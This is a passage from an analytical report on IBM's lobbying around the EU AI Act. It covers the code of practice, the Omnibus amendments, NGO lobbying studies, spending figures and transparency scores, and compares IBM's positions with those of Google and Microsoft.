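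IBM's German subsidiary was more specific about roles. On 26 June 2024 it registered a lobbying project on the Act's practical implementation in Germany, and the project stayed active until 24 June 2026. In the entry, Lobbyregister's *Praxistaugliche nationale Implementierung des EU AI Acts* (2026), IBM supports the Act's "fair" division of liability between the developer and the party that places a system on the market. This wording is imprecise, because the Act mainly allocates regulatory duties and leaves most questions of compensation to other laws, and because the developer is often the firm that places the system on the market. IBM probably meant the division between the maker of a general model and the firm that sells a finished product built on it.

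IBM's position paper *Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit bei KI sichern*, sent to members of the Bundestag on 14 March 2025, supports this reading. IBM welcomed the Act's recognition of different roles along the value chain and wanted lawmakers to hold both creators and deployers accountable in the context in which they develop or use AI. It also welcomed the Act's definition of AI, which follows the OECD's, even though that definition lacks the exclusion for development tools that IBM had sought in 2021. IBM had once asked the Commission to delete the authorities' power to request source code, but now asked only for protection of trade secrets when companies disclose it.

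Both German documents called for European standards as close as possible to those of ISO, the international standards body. This could spare a global company from meeting two sets of rules. The Commission has resisted such alignment in at least one case. Friedrich quotes its view that ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, is designed to serve the organisation's own goals and does not ensure the protection of health, safety and rights that the Act requires.

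### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail of its duties for general-purpose AI to a voluntary code of practice. At a meeting in 2025, IBM and five other companies asked for a code that was "as simple as possible". The joint request does not show which parts IBM itself would have cut.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers and one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. IBM was among the first 26 signatories, which the Commission announced on 1 August, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. It also appears on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list shows that xAI signed only the safety chapter, but shows no such limit for IBM. Meta, which launched the AI Alliance with IBM, is not on the list.

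Signing the code has a practical benefit. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised that enforcement against signatories would focus on whether they follow the code. Other providers have to demonstrate compliance by other means. IBM probably had to do less to follow the code than many other signatories did. If Granite is exempt from the documentation duties and below the systemic-risk threshold, the copyright chapter is the main one that applies. IBM's signature shows that it was willing to work within the rules for models, but it is weak evidence that IBM had changed its mind about whether the EU should have them.

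### The Omnibus and enforcement

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on the agreed text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The amendments postponed those rules, eased requirements for some businesses and banned additional practices.

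IBM's own position on the Omnibus is unclear. In a January 2026 paper, the software association BSA welcomed the Commission's simplification agenda and supported changes that would make the Act clearer and more proportionate (BSA 2026), but that statement was BSA's, not IBM's. The closest evidence from inside IBM is from September 2025, when Friedrich warned that some of the technical standards for high-risk systems would be late and that many drafts were too complex for industry to implement. Friedrich wanted guidance from the authorities and did not call for a postponement. The Omnibus delay is consistent with IBM's 2021 request for more time, and IBM's 2024 agenda opposed unnecessary regulatory burdens, but neither shows that IBM lobbied for the Omnibus.

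Despite the Omnibus, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. IBM's revenue is more than $60 billion a year, so 3 per cent would be close to $2 billion. Downstream firms have a dedicated channel for reporting model providers that break the rules, so the bank could complain if its vendor withheld the required information.

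On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. IBM may have been one of them because it makes Granite. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes a change from a very cooperative style of supervision. The office now expects companies to have their documentation ready, and it asked extra questions of providers of models with systemic risk.

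Compliance with the duty to publish training summaries, one of the few in Article 53 that apply to open models like Granite, was patchy at that point. In early August, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing, not counting models for which enforcement starts only in 2027. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, because providers rarely identified the websites they had collected data from or the versions of the datasets they had used. The lab does not mention IBM, so its findings do not show how well IBM complied.

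## What lobbying research shows about IBM

Much of the research on lobbying over the AI Act comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates and campaigns against corporate influence on the EU. In its two studies of the negotiations, the group accuses "Big Tech" of trying to shift legal duties from model makers to the firms that use their models. IBM publicly argued for something similar, but the group hardly mentions IBM, and the company documents it cites as evidence come mainly from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

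### The study of February 2023

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) is based on documents from freedom-of-information requests, about a dozen interviews, and the lobby meetings that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) recorded. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of these meetings and civil society groups for 13 per cent.

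Google had the most meetings (28), followed by the consumer organisation BEUC (18) and Microsoft (14). IBM is not in the top ten, where the lowest entries had nine, so it had at most nine recorded meetings. Lobbyists averaged fewer than two meetings each, so IBM could have been unusually active without making the top ten.

Schyns mentions IBM once, as a company represented in the Commission's expert group on AI. The study's evidence on general-purpose AI concerns other companies. In July 2022, for example, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that autumn Microsoft told the Czech presidency that the Act did not need a section on them. Schyns asked the companies in the study for comment, and reports that Google and Meta did not respond and Microsoft declined. The study contains no reply from IBM.

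The closest link to IBM is the September 2022 industry statement led by BSA, of which IBM was a member. Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech had asked some small firms in the alliance's network to sign. The alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for small firms. Schyns adds that excluding general-purpose AI would have left these firms with the work of compliance. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign. It said it agrees its positions with its member associations and that the proposed obligations would also cover many European start-ups. Schyns does not say which companies approached the small firms, so there is no basis for attributing those approaches to IBM.

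In the study, Schyns also declared the lobbying a success too soon, calling strict obligations for general-purpose AI "highly unlikely" and describing this as a victory for the tech giants. Four months later Parliament adopted Article 28b, and the final law imposes binding duties on the makers of all general-purpose models.

### The study of November 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that MEPs recorded 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to 12 October, two thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials had 97 meetings, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Google had ten of the Commission meetings. The web text of the study does not name IBM.

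The study relies heavily on position papers that companies sent to EU governments, which the group obtained from Sweden. Meta's was 134 pages long and put its own wording beside the texts of the three EU institutions. The study also quotes minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". IBM had used almost the same words in 2021. The two companies shared an argument, but the similar wording is not evidence that they coordinated.

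The group's summaries are not always exact. It reports that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced foundation models. Its source seems to be Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which contains the same comparison with crash tests for cars. But in that paper Google rejects a different tier, for "general purpose systems at scale", and proposes a code of practice for the most advanced models.

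Sources also use "Big Tech" to mean different companies. Corporate Europe Observatory mostly uses it for Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple. Jascha Bareis makes the same charge about shifting costs downstream in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), but includes Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral had eighteen employees at the time, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Whether or not IBM is part of Big Tech, applying a claim about the group to IBM requires separate evidence.

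### What the meeting counts leave out

IBM's absence from these studies is weak evidence that it lobbied little. Only the MEPs leading work on a law for Parliament or for their political group had to report their meetings. Some reported them only after Schyns contacted them, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI. MEPs' assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report theirs.

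The Council is even harder to study because its diplomats do not have to declare lobby meetings and many member states have no register of them. The second count also stopped before the trilogue of 24 October and the November revolt, when national governments mattered most.

A count of meetings under IBM's own name will probably also miss some of the lobbying done for it by associations and paid intermediaries. If BSA met an MEP on behalf of its members, the meeting would appear under BSA's name. IBM also states that it may pay "intermediaries that advocate on IBM's behalf".

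Corporate Europe Observatory also set out to study the largest American technology companies and chose its documents accordingly. A company outside that focus could therefore have sent similar papers without appearing in its reports.

### IBM compared with Google and Microsoft

The table compares IBM's requests with those of Google and Microsoft, which the group did study. It uses IBM's public papers and, for the other two companies, mostly documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

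| Issue | IBM | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | High-risk uses, not the technology | General-purpose AI only in high-risk applications | The risk of applications, not the technology |
| Who carries the high-risk duties | The client that turns a general tool into a high-risk system | The firm that adapts a general model to a high-risk task | Not the maker of a general tool, who cannot comply without knowing its purpose |
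| Special rules for the most capable models | Not among its 2023 requests | A code of practice written with industry and experts | Yes, with rules for those models only |
| Outside scrutiny | Delete the authorities' power to request source code (2021) | No general duty to allow external testing | Delete Parliament's reference to independent experts |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Supported the disclosure rule for chatbots (2021) | Only for deepfakes | Only for images, audio and video |
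| Disclosing copyrighted training data | No known position of its own | Opposed | Opposed |

The companies agreed most closely on the first two issues, which were also the centre of the dispute. IBM did not simply copy the others, since it published its request in the summer of 2021 and the statements by Google and Microsoft on who should carry the duties date from 2022. But Microsoft had asked the Commission for a meeting within days of the April 2021 proposal, so the dates do not show who thought of the argument first.

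IBM differed from Microsoft and Google on the other issues. By October 2023, Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable foundation models. That would have suited IBM well, because its Granite models were probably far below any such category, but IBM did not publicly ask for it. IBM had also accepted a rule on chatbots that Google and Microsoft later tried to narrow.

IBM and Google also disagreed about open models. In its 2025 paper for the Bundestag, IBM argued that open source is secure because "many eyes" can inspect it. Google had warned in 2023 that some ways of releasing a model let others remove its safety filters. IBM's view fits its business, since it publishes its models for others to modify.

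The comparison probably makes IBM look better than it should, because Google and Microsoft wrote their 2023 papers for governments in the middle of a negotiation, while IBM wrote for the public. Any confidential papers IBM sent in those months might have been more detailed and less diplomatic.

### Spending and access

IBM declared EU lobbying costs of between €1.75 million and €2 million for 2020, and the equivalent of 6.75 full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts. By September 2021 the site listed 124 meetings between IBM and the Commission. These figures cover every subject IBM lobbied on, including taxes, trade and cybersecurity. The entry's list of the main EU initiatives IBM followed, which did not claim to be complete, did not include the AI Act, although IBM had sent the Commission a submission on it in summer 2021.

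*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German lobbying watchdog LobbyControl, gives much larger figures for other companies: at least €10 million a year for Meta, €9 million for Amazon, €8 million for Apple and €7 million for Microsoft. The increases it reports imply that in 2020 Amazon declared about €1.75 million and Apple about €2 million, roughly the same as IBM. An undated page on IBM's website still gives €1.75 million to €2 million for its latest filing. If that page is current, Amazon has increased its declared spending fivefold while IBM's has stayed about the same.

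The companies declare these figures themselves. LobbyControl describes the EU register as "riddled with inaccurate data" and found at least 16 implausibly high entries among the 189 of €1 million or more. LobbyFacts warned that IBM may have overstated its lobbying costs.

IBM's German subsidiary, which reports separately, declared lobbying spending of €980,001 to €990,000 for 2024 in the Bundestag lobby register. The AI Act was one of eight registered projects, along with quantum computing and the digitisation of the armed forces, so the entry doesn't show how much of the money went on AI rules.

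IBM had earlier access through its seat on the Commission's expert group. According to Schyns, nearly half of the group's 52 members represented businesses. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had dropped its "red lines" and called the result "ethics-washing". Schyns attributes no particular change to IBM. The group published its guidelines and recommendations in 2019, two years before the Council's first text on general-purpose AI, so IBM's seat is weak evidence of its influence on that dispute.

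Technical standards offer a more lasting route to influence. A system that follows the European standards for the Act is presumed to comply with it, which gives the people who write the standards considerable power. CEN and CENELEC, which develop the standards, told Schyns that they do not publish participants' names. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much of the standards IBM employees have written. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that all big companies have standardisation teams, while most NGOs lack the time and money. IBM clearly regards standards as part of its policy work, since the German register lists its standards executive, Jochen Friedrich, among the company's twelve lobbyists.

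### The code of practice and the Omnibus

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also investigated the drafting of the code of practice after the Act became law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reported in April 2025 that model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs drafting the code. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and civil society got its own only after the third draft. The reported list of invitees included fifteen American companies. The study names eight, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not IBM. IBM may have been among the other seven, since it makes general-purpose models and joined a separate meeting on the code that year.

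The study names IBM only as a business partner of Accenture, which owned one of the consultancies helping the AI Office with the code. This connection is remote, and the evidence against Google and Microsoft is much stronger. In lobby papers for EU member states, both argued in identical wording that providers should be able to choose whether to consider the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third draft of the code gave them that choice. The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

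Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's Omnibus proposals with lobbying papers. It does not name IBM. The associations CCIA and DigitalEurope, for example, had asked for the rules to be delayed until at least 12 months after standards became available. The Commission did propose a delay, but it also had a practical reason to do so, because the standards were late.

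DigitalEurope replied to the study in February 2026. IBM does not appear to have replied publicly to any of these reports, none of which contains a specific accusation against it.

### Was IBM acting in its own interest?

IBM clearly had a commercial interest in the outcome. The most cynical explanation of its position is that it wanted the law to burden its clients so that it could sell them compliance software. IBM did not release watsonx.governance until 2023, but this only partly counters that explanation, because Watson Studio already helped clients manage the robustness and fairness of their models in 2021.

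Even so, the explanation fits IBM's requests badly. In 2021 IBM asked for a narrower definition of AI, a more selective treatment of HR software and more time before the law applied. Each of these would have reduced or delayed demand for compliance software. Its amendment on who becomes the provider would have created few new customers, because the Commission's text already gave the main duties to a bank that built its own screening tool.

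The better and more ordinary explanation for IBM's requests is that it sold general tools and did not want to be responsible for what clients built with them. Google and Microsoft had the same interest, while small firms that build on other companies' models had the opposite one.

IBM also does not seem to have been trying to keep its models secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects after release. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history and more than 20 points ahead of any other company. The average was about 41, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM met six indicators that no other company met.

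The score is limited as evidence because it measures disclosure, and a company can fully document a biased model. IBM also prepared its own report for the index, and companies that did so scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Corporate clients probably ask for this kind of information, so openness may serve IBM's commercial interests too.

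The result weakens the industry's argument that detailed disclosure is impractical or would reveal too many trade secrets, since IBM discloses far more than its competitors and still sells its models. It also suggests that by 2025 a strict duty to disclose would have been easier for IBM to meet than for most of its rivals. IBM's preference for duties near the point of use is therefore easier to explain as fear of responsibility for clients' systems, or as a sincere belief that risk depends on use, than as a wish for secrecy.

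IBM's openness does not replace a legal duty, however, because a company can withdraw voluntary disclosures. AI21 Labs, another of the three highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. A bank that depends on such information to test its screening tool could not compel a company to provide it without a contract or a law.
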